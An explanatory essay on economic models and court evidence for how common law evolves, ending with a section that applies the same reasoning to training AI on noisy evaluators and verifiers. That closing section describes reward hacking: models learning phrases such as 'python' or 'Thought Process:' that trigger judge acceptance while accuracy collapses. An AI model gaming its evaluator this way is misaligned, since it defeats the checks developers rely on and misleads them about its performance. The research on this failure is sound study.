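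How much the court learns depends on the cost of an investigation compared with the cost of a mistake. Suppose a mistake costs society $10,000. A case in the middle of the uncertain range is the hardest to decide by precedent, because the court has a 50% chance of getting it wrong. Investigating it avoids an expected loss of $5,000 straight away. If an investigation costs less than that, such cases are worth investigating however narrow the range has become, and the law approaches the correct limit.

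If an investigation costs $15,000, the court loses $10,000 on the case itself and must recover that through better decisions later. Suppose the uncertain range covers 40% of all cases. If the court drew the line in the middle of that range without investigating, it would decide 10% of cases wrongly on average. Investigating the middle case halves the range, which cuts the errors to 5% and avoids four mistakes in the next 80 cases, saving $40,000. Once the range has shrunk to 8% of cases, another investigation would avoid less than one mistake in 80 cases and save only $8,000, so the court stops investigating and applies precedent mechanically from then on.

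The law then settles on a mixture of good and bad rules, although every judge in the model wants the good ones. The bad rules persist because no one has enough reason to find out that they are bad, whereas in Cooter and Kornhauser's mixture each jurisdiction keeps switching between good and bad rules. Baker and Mezzetti also find that a sensible court will sometimes decide two identical cases differently, because it applied precedent to one and investigated the other. They argue that insisting on consistency would prevent courts from learning.

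Judges in this model never reach a wrong answer when they investigate. Baker and Mezzetti say that mistakes would not change the main long-run results as long as decisions were informative on average, because the errors would cancel out. Judges who decided at random would not meet that condition, and their investigations would add nothing to the law.

### Facts that end an argument

Better information can also stop judges from disagreeing. *Stare Decisis* (Fernandez and Ponzetto, 2010) compares the law before and after courts can observe a relevant fact.

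In the model, whether a precaution is worth taking depends on two facts, each on a scale from 0 to 1. For a delivery van, these might be how crowded the street is and how badly the driver can see. Slowing down is worthwhile if the two numbers add up to at least 1. At first, courts can observe only how crowded the street was. If needless and missing precautions are equally bad, their best rule is to hold a driver who didn't slow down liable when crowding is at least 0.5. This rule gets a quarter of cases wrong. Half the errors are on busy streets with good visibility, where the rule makes drivers slow down needlessly, and half on quiet streets with poor visibility, where it lets them drive too fast.

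Any rule based on crowding alone leads to mistakes, so judges who sympathise with drivers and judges who sympathise with pedestrians disagree about where to draw the line, and the law keeps fluctuating around their average view. Once courts can also observe visibility, they can use a rule that leads to no mistakes. Every judge in the model prefers that rule, whichever side they sympathise with, and the law gradually settles on it.

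Strong precedent helps while courts cannot observe visibility, because it restrains biased judges. Once courts can observe it, precedent only delays an improvement that all the judges want. Polarised judges, who previously made the law worse, now improve it faster than moderate ones, because a judge who strongly dislikes one kind of mistake will take more trouble to remove it. However, Fernandez and Ponzetto leave out judges so biased that they would want a rule known to be inefficient, and do not explain how courts come to observe visibility.

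Judges might learn what they need to know from the parties. *The Quality of Law* (Hadfield 2006) models defendants who know something about their circumstances that the court doesn't, such as what a safety device costs in their industry. They can pay to present evidence about it. The court may misread the evidence, but its errors don't favour either side, so defendants who deserve to win are more likely to convince it.

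Suppose $50,000 is at stake and the evidence costs $20,000 to prepare. If deserving defendants convince the court 70% of the time and undeserving ones 30% of the time, the evidence is worth $35,000 to a deserving defendant and $15,000 to an undeserving one, so only deserving defendants pay for it. Over time the evidence and arguments build up into shared expertise, and judges who can draw on it make fewer errors.

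Hadfield finds that courts won't adapt a rule unless evidence costs no more than the amount at stake, judges have enough reason to take the trouble, and judges don't make too many errors to begin with. The risk of a mistake discourages judges from adapting a rule. If they won't adapt it, defendants have little reason to educate them, and the errors continue. Litigants can therefore make moderately competent judges more competent, but they may never start educating judges who know almost nothing. Hadfield adds that undeserving defendants may pay for misleading evidence, which slows judges' learning.

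### Disputes that the rules prevent

Hadfield's 2006 model deliberately leaves out her 1992 objection that courts see a biased sample of disputes. The bias comes from the rules courts are trying to assess, because legal rules change what people do and therefore which disputes arise.

The swimming pools show how this can happen. Suppose the standard requires four lifeguards, two more than it should. An operator who hires four pays $60,000 in wages and owes nothing when a swimmer is hurt. If he hired two, he would pay $30,000 in wages and an average of $36,000 in damages, so he hires four. Every other operator does the same, and the total cost per pool, including injuries, is $73,000 instead of $66,000. Injured swimmers have no case against a pool that met the standard, so no court hears that the fourth lifeguard costs $15,000 and prevents only $9,000 of harm, and the standard remains in place.

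More extreme standards are easier to correct. If the law required five lifeguards, operators would save money by hiring two and paying damages, and courts could learn from the resulting lawsuits that the standard was too high. If it required only one, injured swimmers would point to the missing second lifeguard. So the steady improvement that Cooter and colleagues describe works well when a standard is too low, but it can stop short when a standard is moderately too high.

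Hadfield contrasted courts with legislatures, which can investigate whatever they like, including pools that nobody has sued. Rubin puts her conclusion strongly, saying that judges cannot move towards efficiency even if they want to. Depoorter and Rubin describe the problem as a small sample, but the main difficulty is how the sample is selected. A judge would learn nothing about smaller teams from 5,000 pools that all have four lifeguards, but could learn a lot from 50 pools chosen at random.

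Baker and Mezzetti avoid this problem by assuming that cases arrive at random from the same distribution whatever the law is. They call this a reasonable first approximation if people misunderstand the law or think they are unlikely to face a lawsuit. They have a point, since a pool operator who misreads the regulations and hires two lifeguards provides the case that the court needs. But if the assumption holds only because people break the law by mistake, courts will learn least where people know the law and obey it.

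*Endogenous cases and the evolution of the common law* (Parameswaran, 2018) extends Baker and Mezzetti's framework so that rulings affect later cases. A court regulates a series of firms that cause a nuisance, such as noise, and doesn't know how harmful it is. Suppose it has established that producing 20 units a day is reasonable and that producing 90 is not. A factory producing 20 could earn another $5,000 by producing 25, but it would owe $20,000 if the court found that level unreasonable. If the true limit is equally likely to be anywhere between 20 and 90, the chance of that finding is about 7%, so the factory's expected liability is about $1,400. Because this is less than the $5,000 gain, the factory expands, and the court gets a case to learn from.

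After several cases, the uncertain range may be only ten units wide. Five more units would then carry a 50% risk, for an average cost of $10,000, so no factory will take it. Parameswaran shows more generally that the law settles because firms lose their incentive to make legally controversial choices, and that the settled law may be unclear and inefficient. Courts face a related trade-off when they write opinions, because a broad opinion gives firms more certainty but may misclassify conduct that no court has examined. If firms then avoid that conduct, the mistake will be hard to discover.

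This partly answers Hadfield. Courts in Parameswaran's model do learn, and so can improve the law, even though their own rulings shape the cases they see. But they can stop learning before they find the best rule, for the reason Hadfield gave. To get further, they need evidence from outside the disputes that the current law produces. For instance, a judge might look at accident figures from a neighbouring state that requires only two lifeguards.

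### Why memory matters

Informative rulings improve the law much more if courts combine them. Courts in the two-rule chain don't, because their only record of the past is the rule now in force, so a single mistaken ruling cancels everything that earlier judges got right. As a result, when judges are right 60% of the time and litigants challenge both rules equally often, the good rule is in force only 60% of the time, even after ten thousand rulings.

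Suppose instead that a court looks up every earlier ruling on the question and adopts the rule that most of them favoured. The eighteenth-century French mathematician Condorcet showed that if each judge is more likely to be right than wrong, and the judges err independently, the majority's chance of being right approaches 100% as the number of judges grows. This result is now called the jury theorem. Rubin reports that Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager applied it to panels of judges in 1986 and found that larger panels are more accurate. The theorem also applies when a court counts rulings that different judges made years apart.

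| Rulings counted | Each judge right 60% of the time | Right 50% of the time | Right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 50% | 40% |
| 5 | 68% | 50% | 32% |
| 25 | 85% | 50% | 15% |
| 101 | 98% | 50% | 2% |

The majority does so well because luck evens out over many rulings. If judges are right 60% of the time, about 61 out of 101 rulings will be correct on average, usually within five or so, and a majority needs only 51. Adding rulings doesn't help if judges are right only half the time, and it makes the majority more likely to be wrong if they are right 40% of the time.

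Precedents that fade are somewhere between the chain and the full count. Suppose a court keeps a running score, moves it a tenth of the way towards each new ruling, as in the speed-limit example, and applies whichever rule the score favours. Older rulings gradually lose weight, so the score is about as informative as a count of 19 rulings. If judges are right 60% of the time, the court is right about 81% of the time, and further rulings won't raise that figure.

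However, precedent also influences the judges whose rulings a court would want to count, and the more readily they follow each other, the less their agreement proves. If each judge after the first follows the previous one without examining the question, a line of 25 rulings contains only one independent opinion. In Baker and Mezzetti's model, a decision that merely applies precedent adds nothing to what the court knows. If 76 out of 101 rulings merely applied precedent, only the other 25 would carry independent information, and they would justify at most 85% confidence, not 98%.

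Precedent also makes the law depend on the order in which courts hear disputes, except under implausible conditions, according to a result of Kornhauser's that Rubin summarises. The order would not affect a count of independent rulings.

Kornhauser showed that even a count can be ambiguous. Suppose a driver must pay only if he was careless and his carelessness caused the injury. One judge thinks both are true, a second thinks he was careless but didn't cause the injury, and a third thinks he caused it but wasn't careless. Two of the three judges find carelessness and two find causation, but only one would make him pay. Rubin calls this the doctrinal paradox. A court that pools past opinions has to decide whether to count the judges' answers on each issue or their final results.

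### Errors that judges share

Judges who err independently are usually harder to find than judges who are more accurate than a coin flip. They read the same textbooks, hear the same expert witnesses and may see the same unrepresentative disputes. How much this matters depends on the kind of error they share.

In one hypothetical group of judges, each is right 70% of the time on four questions in five. On the fifth, they all rely on the same faulty evidence, and each is right only 20% of the time. In a second group, the judges all lean towards defendants, like the one described earlier. Each is right 95% of the time when the pro-defendant rule is good and 25% of the time when it is bad. Each judge in both groups is right 60% of the time overall, with an average gap of 0.2.

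| Rulings counted | Independent errors | Misled together on one question in five | Shared lean towards defendants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 5 | 68% | 68% | 55% |
| 25 | 85% | 79% | 50% |
| 101 | 98% | 80% | 50% |

More rulings cannot raise the misled judges' accuracy above 80%, because the majority almost always gets the fifth question wrong. In general, the limit is the share of questions on which a typical judge is more likely to be right than wrong. With five rulings, these judges do as well as independent ones, so someone who tested only small panels would not notice the problem.

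Following the majority does harm when judges all lean toward defendants, because the majority sides with defendants on practically every question, while a single judge sometimes rules for plaintiffs. The rulings are still informative because these judges choose the pro-defendant rule 95% of the time when it is good and 75% of the time when it is bad, or 85% overall. A court could correct for the lean by adopting the pro-defendant rule only when more than 85% of past rulings on the question favoured it. With 101 independent rulings by such judges, it would be right about 99% of the time. The court could calculate the 85% figure from rulings across many questions without knowing the right answer to any of them, provided that each side deserved to win about half.

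The misled judges' rulings can't be corrected this way, because they don't show which questions had faulty evidence. Hadfield's biased sample of disputes can produce this kind of error. If every pool in the country has four lifeguards because the law requires it, a hundred courts may agree that four is the right number, though none has seen a pool run with two.

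## What court records say about the models

Published court decisions are a poor guide to the litigation rate because they leave out disputes that the parties settled. To find out whether people challenge bad rules more often than good ones, a researcher would have to count all the disputes that arose under each rule. Decisions are more useful for studying overturning probabilities, since they record how judges treated the rules being challenged. Most researchers have tested whether the law ended up where a model predicts, without estimating either quantity.

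### Thirty-five years of one American rule

Richard Posner, whose claim about efficiency started the debate, later helped to test it. In *The Evolution of a Legal Rule* (2010), Niblett, Posner and Shleifer followed the economic loss rule through American state courts. The rule stops people who have lost only money from suing in tort, the branch of law that covers accidents and other wrongs outside contracts. If a builder fits windows badly and they let in the rain, the owner can sue in tort for furniture the rain ruins but not for the cost of refitting the windows, though he may have a claim for that under his contract.

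Niblett and colleagues think this rule is probably efficient in the construction industry, because owners and builders can agree in advance who will bear such losses and they know their business better than a judge does. They collected all 461 state appeal decisions they could find on the rule in construction disputes from 1970 to 2005, and recorded whether each court applied the rule or made an exception. Most states accept some exceptions, such as fraud. The researchers called the other exceptions idiosyncratic, because for every case decided on one of them, they could find a similar case in which a court had applied the rule. Colorado, for example, lets homeowners sue builders in tort for purely financial losses, while neighbouring Utah doesn't.

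Courts applied the rule in 63% of the cases, made a generally recognised exception in 25% and made an idiosyncratic one in 12%. If the law was converging on the rule with its usual exceptions, the idiosyncratic ones should have disappeared. They did become rarer until the mid-1990s, and Niblett and colleagues admit that they would have reported convergence if they had written ten years earlier. But then courts began to adopt exceptions that other courts had already rejected, and no change in the industry explained this. States also differed. New York courts made exceptions of some kind in 16% of cases and California courts in 53%, and exceptions were becoming rarer in California and more common in Florida. Region, economic growth, the way states choose judges and the judges' political leanings did not explain the differences.

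At least one judge dissented in 19% of the cases with an idiosyncratic exception, compared with 9% of those with a generally recognised one. The dissenters saw the same facts as the majority, so it is less likely that the courts made idiosyncratic exceptions because of facts that a researcher can't see.

These results are evidence against the claim that litigation or well-meaning judges will make the law settle on an efficient rule, and against Ponzetto and Fernandez's prediction that case law becomes more predictable over time. Strong precedent could explain why the law had not settled after 35 years, but it would not explain why the law reversed direction.

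Cooter and Kornhauser's prediction of a mixture of good and bad rules fits the court records better. In their kind of model, states keep switching rules, and at any moment different states have different ones. However, if the chances of challenge and replacement are constant, the overall mixture should approach its long-run level and stay near it, not fall and then rise. The rise in idiosyncratic exceptions after 1994 may be partly luck, since a trend that strong would appear by chance about 7% of the time.

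The decisions were consistent with the rule and its usual exceptions 88% of the time. Judges who flipped coins would have ruled for each version of the rule about half the time, however selective the litigants were. In 61 of the consistent decisions, the court approved an idiosyncratic exception but found that the plaintiff didn't qualify for it. Even if these count as departures from the rule, the decisions favor it by about three to one. So the judges were not ruling at random, but a shared liking for contract law would produce the same figures as knowing which rule was better.

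The pattern fits Gennaioli and Shleifer's account of judges who disagree and keep unsettling each other's work. It gives less support to their hope that distinguishing cases improves the law, because other courts had already considered many of the later exceptions. Sympathy may explain some of the exceptions. Courts made idiosyncratic exceptions in 18% of cases where a weak plaintiff, such as a homeowner, sued a strong defendant, and in 7% of cases where both sides were strong. But the rate was also 18% when a strong plaintiff sued a weak defendant, though there were only 34 such cases.

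Some evidence suggests that courts learn. States that heard more of these cases used fewer idiosyncratic exceptions, and within the busier states the first ten decisions contained more of them than later decisions. But experience did not prevent the reversal, since most of the idiosyncratic exceptions after 1996 came from states with at least ten cases.

### How a challenge reaches court

In the same decisions, as courts came to accept the economic loss rule, fewer plaintiffs alleged negligence and more alleged fraud or careless misstatements, which the rule was less likely to block. Plaintiffs were looking for a claim that would win, and they would have done the same whether the rule was efficient or wasteful.

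Lawyers also influence which rules are challenged. Depoorter and Rubin describe a 1994 model in which plaintiffs' lawyers are the repeat players. These lawyers gain when the law allows larger awards and more kinds of claim, whether or not those changes are efficient, and no equally committed group opposes them.

A Glasgow claimants' law firm was behind the best-known change in British accident law. In *Donoghue v. Stevenson*, a Scottish woman said she had fallen ill after drinking ginger beer from a bottle with a snail in it. Somebody else had bought the drink, so she could not sue under a contract, and before 1932 manufacturers were generally not liable to people in her position. Deakin (2015), in *Law as Evolution, Evolution as Social Order*, notes that the firm had already tried and failed to get the question before the highest court. This time the case reached the House of Lords, which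 ruled for the woman by a bare majority. Without the firm's persistence, the old rule might have lasted decades longer.

One of the dissenting judges, Lord Buckmaster, argued that many people must have been injured in this way before, yet only one such case had succeeded. He took this as evidence that the law was against the claimant. The lack of successful cases could equally be evidence that a bad rule discourages the lawsuits that might change it, as Landes and Posner expected.

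Deakin also explains why a challenge may not produce the best replacement. To change the rule, the judges in the majority had to explain away the precedents against liability and find others that supported it. Deakin compares this reliance on precedent to inheritance in biology and says that Priest's theory leaves it out. In the earlier example, judges picked a replacement at random from 100 rules, but real judges mostly choose rules close to existing doctrine, so they may never try a much better one. Deakin concludes that many inefficient rules will persist and that legislatures often have to correct them. His case study makes this mechanism believable, but he does not estimate what the old rule cost, and we can't infer from a case famous for changing the law how many bad rules went unchallenged.

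### One history and two explanations

Judges' preferences and selection by litigants both seem to have shaped the negligence rule. Miceli attributes its history first to the judges' preferences and then to the litigants' selection. He compares the rule to an exaptation, the biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Elisabeth Vrba's term for a feature that arose for one purpose, or for none, and proved useful for another.

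Different combinations of litigant and judge behavior would produce the same mix of rules. Suppose negligence is in force in 90% of jurisdictions, which is odds of 9 to 1. Judges who decided by coin flip would produce those odds if litigants challenged strict liability nine times as often as negligence. If litigants challenged both rules equally often, judges would produce the same odds by overturning strict liability in 90% of challenges and negligence in 10%. The odds would also be 9 to 1 if litigants challenged strict liability three times as often as negligence and judges overturned strict liability in 75% of challenges and negligence in 25%. A historian would have to count the challenges to each rule and their outcomes to tell these cases apart.

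Liability for defective products moved back towards strict liability in the twentieth century, which Miceli links to a shift in sympathy towards accident victims. This exception doesn't settle the question either. If selection explains why negligence survived in some fields and judges' preferences explain why it declined in this one, almost any history would fit the theory. A better test would compare states where judges' preferences changed at different times while the cost of going to court stayed the same.

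### Two centuries of growing inertia

The largest body of evidence concerns the speed of legal change. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *When Common Law Ages*, analysed 3,976,542 American judicial opinions from 1800 to 2000. They measured how far each one broke with earlier law by looking at what later judges cited. If a ruling makes older cases obsolete, later judges will cite it without citing the cases it relied on. The measure is

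*D* = (*n*<sub>new</sub> − *n*<sub>both</sub>) / (*n*<sub>new</sub> + *n*<sub>both</sub> + *n*<sub>old</sub>)

where *n*<sub>new</sub> is the number of later cases that cite only the ruling, *n*<sub>both</sub> the number that cite both the ruling and its sources, and *n*<sub>old</sub> the number that cite only the sources. If these numbers are 50, 20 and 30, *D* is 0.3. *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 decision that ended legal segregation in American public schools, scores 0.33. *Plessy v. Ferguson*, the 1896 decision that had upheld segregation, scores 0.03.

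The average disruption score fell steeply in the nineteenth century and more slowly in the twentieth. A typical ruling from 1954, the year of *Brown*, scored about 0.1. Scores fell in both state and federal courts, apart from a brief federal surge after the Civil War. US Supreme Court rulings were on average more than three times as disruptive as those of lower federal courts.

Lee and colleagues suggest two causes. One is the growing quantity of precedent: each time the population doubled, the number of accumulated cases more than tripled. The other is political division on the Supreme Court, which may make lower courts cautious because they can't predict how the Court will treat a bold ruling. The evidence for both is correlational, and the link with the quantity of precedent disappears in the data for 1937 to 2000, the only years for which the researchers could measure political division.

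Miceli proved that stronger precedent slows legal change without altering the long-run share of good rules. The decline in disruption fits the claim about slower change, but it can't test the claim about good rules. *D* doesn't measure whether a change was for the better, so a ruling that replaced a good rule with a bad one could score as high as *Brown*.

A decline in the rate at which judges overturn rules could be a sign that the law has improved. If judges overturn 80% of the bad rules that come before them and 20% of the good ones, and every jurisdiction starts with the bad rule, they overturn the existing rule in 80% of challenges at first. Once the law has settled, four in five challenges concern the good rule, and the judges overturn the existing rule in only 32% of challenges, although their respect for precedent hasn't changed.

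If judges really have become more deferential, this matters most where circumstances change, because precedent then makes the law worse as well as slower to change. Judges who follow precedent in 90% of cases overturn rules a tenth as often as they otherwise would, which has the same effect as cutting litigation to a tenth. In the earlier example, where the better rule sometimes became the worse one, that lowered the good rule's share from about 71% to 58%.

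### Biases in the laboratory

Researchers can give judges the same case with one detail changed in an experiment, which they can't do with court records. Depoorter and Rubin report biases from such experiments, including anchoring, in which a number pulls a person's estimate towards it even when the number is irrelevant, and hindsight bias, in which an accident seems more predictable once it has happened. Some studies suggest that the effects are weaker in judges than in other people.

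These two biases would affect the overturning probabilities differently. An irrelevant number acts as noise, which brings *q*<sub>B</sub> and *q*<sub>G</sub> closer together. Suppose judges who would otherwise overturn 80% of bad rules and 20% of good ones decide a quarter of their cases based on such a number, in effect by flipping a coin. They then overturn 72.5% of bad rules and 27.5% of good ones. If litigants challenge bad rules three times as often, the good rule's share falls from 92% to 89%. The loss is small, but it would be larger if one side could choose the number, as a plaintiff does when demanding damages.

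Hindsight leads judges to overestimate the benefit of precautions. In the earlier pool example, a third lifeguard costs $15,000 and prevents $14,000 of expected harm, so two are enough. If a court that has just heard about a drowning overestimates the benefit by 10%, it will value the third lifeguard at $15,400 and require three. Operators will then hire three to avoid liability, and no court will see a pool with two. Other judges would tend to make the same mistake, so a majority vote among them would not correct it.

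The experiments don't provide values for *q*<sub>G</sub> and *q*<sub>B</sub>. Many of them concern how much money to award or how long a sentence to impose, which is a different task from choosing a rule. Appeal courts, which make most precedents, can also correct some of trial judges' errors.

Judges' pay may have biased them more reliably than any mental habit. For most of English legal history, several courts could hear the same kinds of case, and judges received a fee for each case. Klerman (2007), in *Jurisdictional Competition and the Evolution of the Common Law*, argues that because plaintiffs chose the court, judges competed for business by making the law more favourable to plaintiffs. Zywicki takes a more favourable view of competition, holding that it drove the courts towards efficient law.

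### Deciding which rule was good

To estimate *q*<sub>B</sub> and *q*<sub>G</sub>, a researcher has to label the rules, usually using their own economic reasoning. On a strict view of the economic loss rule, every exception is a mistake, so courts got 37% of the 461 cases wrong. If the generally recognised exceptions are efficient, courts got 12% wrong.

Courts disagree about those exceptions too. One of them lets a general contractor sue the architect for financial losses even if they have no contract with each other. Niblett and colleagues thought this efficient because the two don't have to make a contract. According to SCOTXblog's *The economic loss rule in Texas is more restrictive than the Restatement*, the Texas Supreme Court rejected such claims, partly because a clear rule lets people do business with more confidence. Both are reasonable economic arguments, and choosing between them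 would require figures on what each rule costs. Farnsworth's *The Economic Loss Rule* calls the rule's development the most confusing in American tort law in the past generation. It also describes an attempt to define the rule more clearly by the American Law Institute, which publishes influential summaries of the law. Wider agreement on a definition would make the law more uniform, but it would not show that the chosen version costs the least.

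It is uncertain whether negligence is better than strict liability. Miceli prefers negligence because it gives victims a reason to be careful. But he acknowledges that a careful railway pays nothing for the accidents that still happen, so it may run too many trains, which strict liability would correct. He doesn't estimate which effect is larger.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Legal Philosophy*, economists who interpret a doctrine as efficient are claiming that it is efficient within some model that one might attribute to judges, and they don't base that attribution on what the judges wrote. An economist with enough freedom to choose the model can find a justification for most rules that have lasted.

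Richard Zerbe is more optimistic. He holds that the evidence does show a tendency towards efficiency, and that this is because judges look for justice, which largely coincides with efficiency. An experiment reported in *Thinking Like (Law-And-) Economists* (2019) gives this some support. People read short descriptions of disputes based on famous cases, and rated the judge's decision as fairer when it followed economists' prescriptions for efficiency. If judges have similar intuitions, a judge who had never thought about efficiency could still be informative. But economists' reasoning determined which decisions counted as efficient, so the experiment shows that ordinary people agree with economists, and both may be wrong about the costs.

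A more independent test would compare outcomes under different rules. Colorado and Utah treat homeowners' claims against builders differently, so a researcher could compare repair bills, insurance premiums, legal fees and house prices in the two states, after adjusting for other differences between them. Niblett and colleagues had the decisions to identify such pairs of states but did not collect data on the costs.

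## Training AI on the judgments of weak evaluators

Developers train AI models on large numbers of judgments about the models' answers. Many of these judgments come from weak evaluators, meaning people or models that judge AI output with substantial error, often on work they could not do themselves. Researchers can make any share of the judgments wrong and observe how the model changes. Nobody can run the same experiment on courts to see how their errors affect the law.

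### One judgment, several uses

Suppose a chatbot writes two explanations of a tax rule, and an evaluator who knows little about tax prefers the wrong one. The developer can use that judgment as a label and train the chatbot to write more like the preferred explanation. The developer can also use it to train a reward model, a second model that learns to predict evaluators' preferences and then scores millions of answers that no person reads. Or the developer can use it as a filter, keeping the wrong explanation in the next chatbot's training data and discarding the right one.

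The evaluator may be a language model that grades other models' answers. According to the survey *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), once such verdicts agreed well enough with human ones, developers began using them to compare models, train reward models and filter machine-written training data. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) reports that most developers either treat a model judge's verdicts as the truth or apply rough corrections, without estimating how often the judge is wrong.

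An evaluator's mistaken judgment in training affects the model's later answers, much as a mistaken precedent affects later cases. But one such judgment barely changes the model, while a single precedent can decide the next case.

### From acceptance rates to accuracy

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions of one kind and gets 200 right. The evaluator accepts 60% of the correct answers and 40% of the wrong ones, so it accepts 120 correct answers and 320 wrong ones. If the developer trains the model to imitate the accepted answers and it reproduces their proportion of correct answers, about 27% of its new answers (120 out of every 440) will be correct.

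In general, let *p* be the share of correct answers, *t* the rate at which the evaluator accepts correct answers and *f* the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. After one round of training, the share is

*p*′ = *p* *t* / (*p* *t* + (1 − *p*) *f*)

and subtracting *p* from both sides gives

*p*′ − *p* = *p*(1 − *p*)(*t* − *f*) / (*p* *t* + (1 − *p*) *f*)

The denominator is the share of all answers that the evaluator accepts. It is positive, so it affects the size of the change but not its direction. The share of correct answers rises if *t* is greater than *f*, falls if *t* is smaller, and has no tendency to do either if they are equal.

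Reinforcement learning, in which a model gets a reward for each accepted answer, leads to nearly the same rule. The average reward is *p* *t* + (1 − *p*) *f*, and correct answers beat that average by (1 − *p*)(*t* − *f*). If training makes each kind of answer more common in proportion to its present share and its advantage over the average, then

d*p*/d*τ* = *k* *p*(1 − *p*)(*t* − *f*)

where *τ* is training time and *k* is the speed of learning. Learning is fastest when the model gets half its answers right. A model that never produces a correct answer learns nothing, because there is nothing for the evaluator to accept.

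Accepting an answer corresponds to upholding a rule, so the gap *t* − *f* equals *q*<sub>B</sub> − *q*<sub>G</sub> for judges. The evaluator in the example is therefore as informative as the noisy judge with the 60% and 40% rates. Without help from litigants, such judges left the good rule in force only 60% of the time. Each round of training multiplies the odds of a correct answer by *t*/*f*, or 1.5. A model that gives correct answers 20% of the time at the start reaches 65% after five rounds, 94% after ten and 99.9% after twenty.

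In litigation, a single mistaken ruling can bring back a bad rule, whereas training in effect combines many judgments, like the votes in the jury theorem. An evaluator who rejects a correct answer doesn't turn it into a wrong one, and correct answers become more common as long as the evaluator rejects wrong answers more often than correct ones.

Courts had one advantage because litigants could single out bad rules for them. An evaluator that sees every answer doesn't get this help, so if it judges at random, accuracy only drifts up or down by chance.

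### Experiments with noisy verifiers

In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) tested this rule on Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model learning to write Python programs. They used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common method that compares several answers to the same problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Their equation for GRPO squares *p*(1 − *p*) and divides by the spread of the rewards, which changes the speed of learning, but the sign of *t* − *f* still determines its direction.

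The model trained on 10,239 problems, writing eight programs each time it attempted one. An automatic checker, or verifier, ran the programs against tests, and the researchers then reversed some of its verdicts at random. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of 594 separate problems at the first attempt. The table shows its accuracy after 1,410 training steps, averaged over five runs.

| Correct programs accepted (*t*) | Wrong programs accepted (*f*) | *t* − *f* | Accuracy after training |
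|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 90% | 20% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 30% | 0% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 100% | 70% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 50% | 60% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

A verifier that rejected 70% of correct programs still improved the model, but one slightly worse than a coin flip almost destroyed the model's ability to program. The length limit may explain part of that collapse, because the software gave no reward to programs that exceeded it. Accepting wrong programs also did more harm than rejecting correct ones when the gap was the same.

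Rad and colleagues predict that random noise changes only the speed of learning, so a model trained with a noisy but informative verifier should eventually catch up with one trained with a perfect verifier. Their training runs are consistent with this but too short to confirm it, since the models with noisier verifiers were still behind when training ended.

Noise does lower the final accuracy if developers penalise the model for moving away from its original behaviour, as they often do to keep training stable. Under the simple rule, the odds of a correct answer then settle at the original odds times *e*<sup>(*t* − *f*)/*β*</sup>, where *β* is the strength of the penalty. If a model starts at 20% accuracy (odds of 0.25) and *β* is 0.2, a perfect evaluator multiplies the odds by about 148, which raises accuracy to 97%. The evaluator with the 60% and 40% rates multiplies them by only 2.7, which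 raises accuracy to 40%. The result is more like the court chain because the penalty favours the model's original behaviour, including its mistakes.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of verifier errors and found that random errors mostly slow learning down. In one study, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, and a model still improved from 5% to 72% on a mathematics test, compared with 76% when all the rewards were correct. But a different model, Llama-3.1-8B, collapsed when they reversed the rewards on 30% of the questions, so random errors sometimes do more than slow learning down.

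The rule also fails to explain an experiment in which random rewards raised another model's mathematics score by 21 points, compared with 29 points for correct rewards. The gains from random rewards were small or absent in other families of models and largely vanished on a newer test. The model may already have been trained on the older test questions, or a detail of the training method may have reinforced methods that already worked well for it. Gupta and Joshi regard the question as open, but under either explanation a rising score doesn't prove that the evaluator was informative.

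### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

In the same review, training on the judgments of judges that were right at most 81% of the time made a model worse, while training on those of judges that were right at least 92% of the time improved it. If the less accurate judges' errors had been random, 81% accuracy should have been more than enough to improve the model, so their errors probably followed a pattern.

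The simple rule treats all wrong answers alike. Suppose instead that a model gives correct answers 60% of the time, ordinary wrong answers 39.9% of the time, and wrong answers that open with a particular phrase 0.1% of the time. The evaluator accepts 80% of the correct answers, 20% of the ordinary wrong ones, and all of the wrong ones that open with the phrase. Each round of training multiplies the share of each kind of answer by its acceptance rate, then rescales the shares to add up to 100%.

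| Rounds of training | Correct answers | Answers the evaluator accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 56% |
| 5 | 99% | 80% |
| 10 | 98% | 80% |
| 20 | 87% | 83% |
| 30 | 43% | 91% |
| 40 | 7% | 99% |

After the first few rounds, most of the remaining wrong answers contain the phrase, so *f* has risen from 20% to almost 100% and is greater than *t*. Someone who watched only the acceptance rate would think the model was still improving. The evaluator would also have seemed reliable in a test before training, because it was right about 80% of the answers.

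One controlled study in Gupta and Joshi's review produced this kind of collapse on simple arithmetic. When the verifier accepted any answer containing the word "python", the model's final accuracy was 0.6%, compared with 86% for a model trained with a clean verifier. If a trigger worked only half the time, the model did not learn to use it. The simple rule gives the same result, because an answer that the evaluator accepts 50% of the time becomes less common relative to correct answers that it accepts 80% of the time.

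Models also find weaknesses that nobody planted. A language model acting as judge tended to approve answers that opened with generic phrases. After another model was trained against this judge, 94% of the trained model's outputs consisted of the words "Thought Process:". With a different judge, five of ten training runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers.

A verifier's exposure depends on what it checks. On one mathematics test, a program that compared final answers wrongly rejected 10% of the correct ones and accepted none of the wrong ones. A language model wrongly rejected 16% and accepted 34%. The share of correct answers accepted minus the share of wrong answers accepted, *t* − *f*, is therefore 0.9 for the program and about 0.5 for the language model. Some of the wrong answers the language model accepts may also share a feature that triggers acceptance. An evaluator can also become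 less reliable when the model it judges is stronger. One judge without access to reference answers accepted 32% of wrong answers from weak models and 83% from strong ones.

Occasional use of an accurate verifier has limited benefit. In the arithmetic experiments, using one at every tenth training step delayed the damage from milder triggers. Preventing a collapse required using one at every second step, and even then the model kept using the trigger.

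### Where repeated filtering leads

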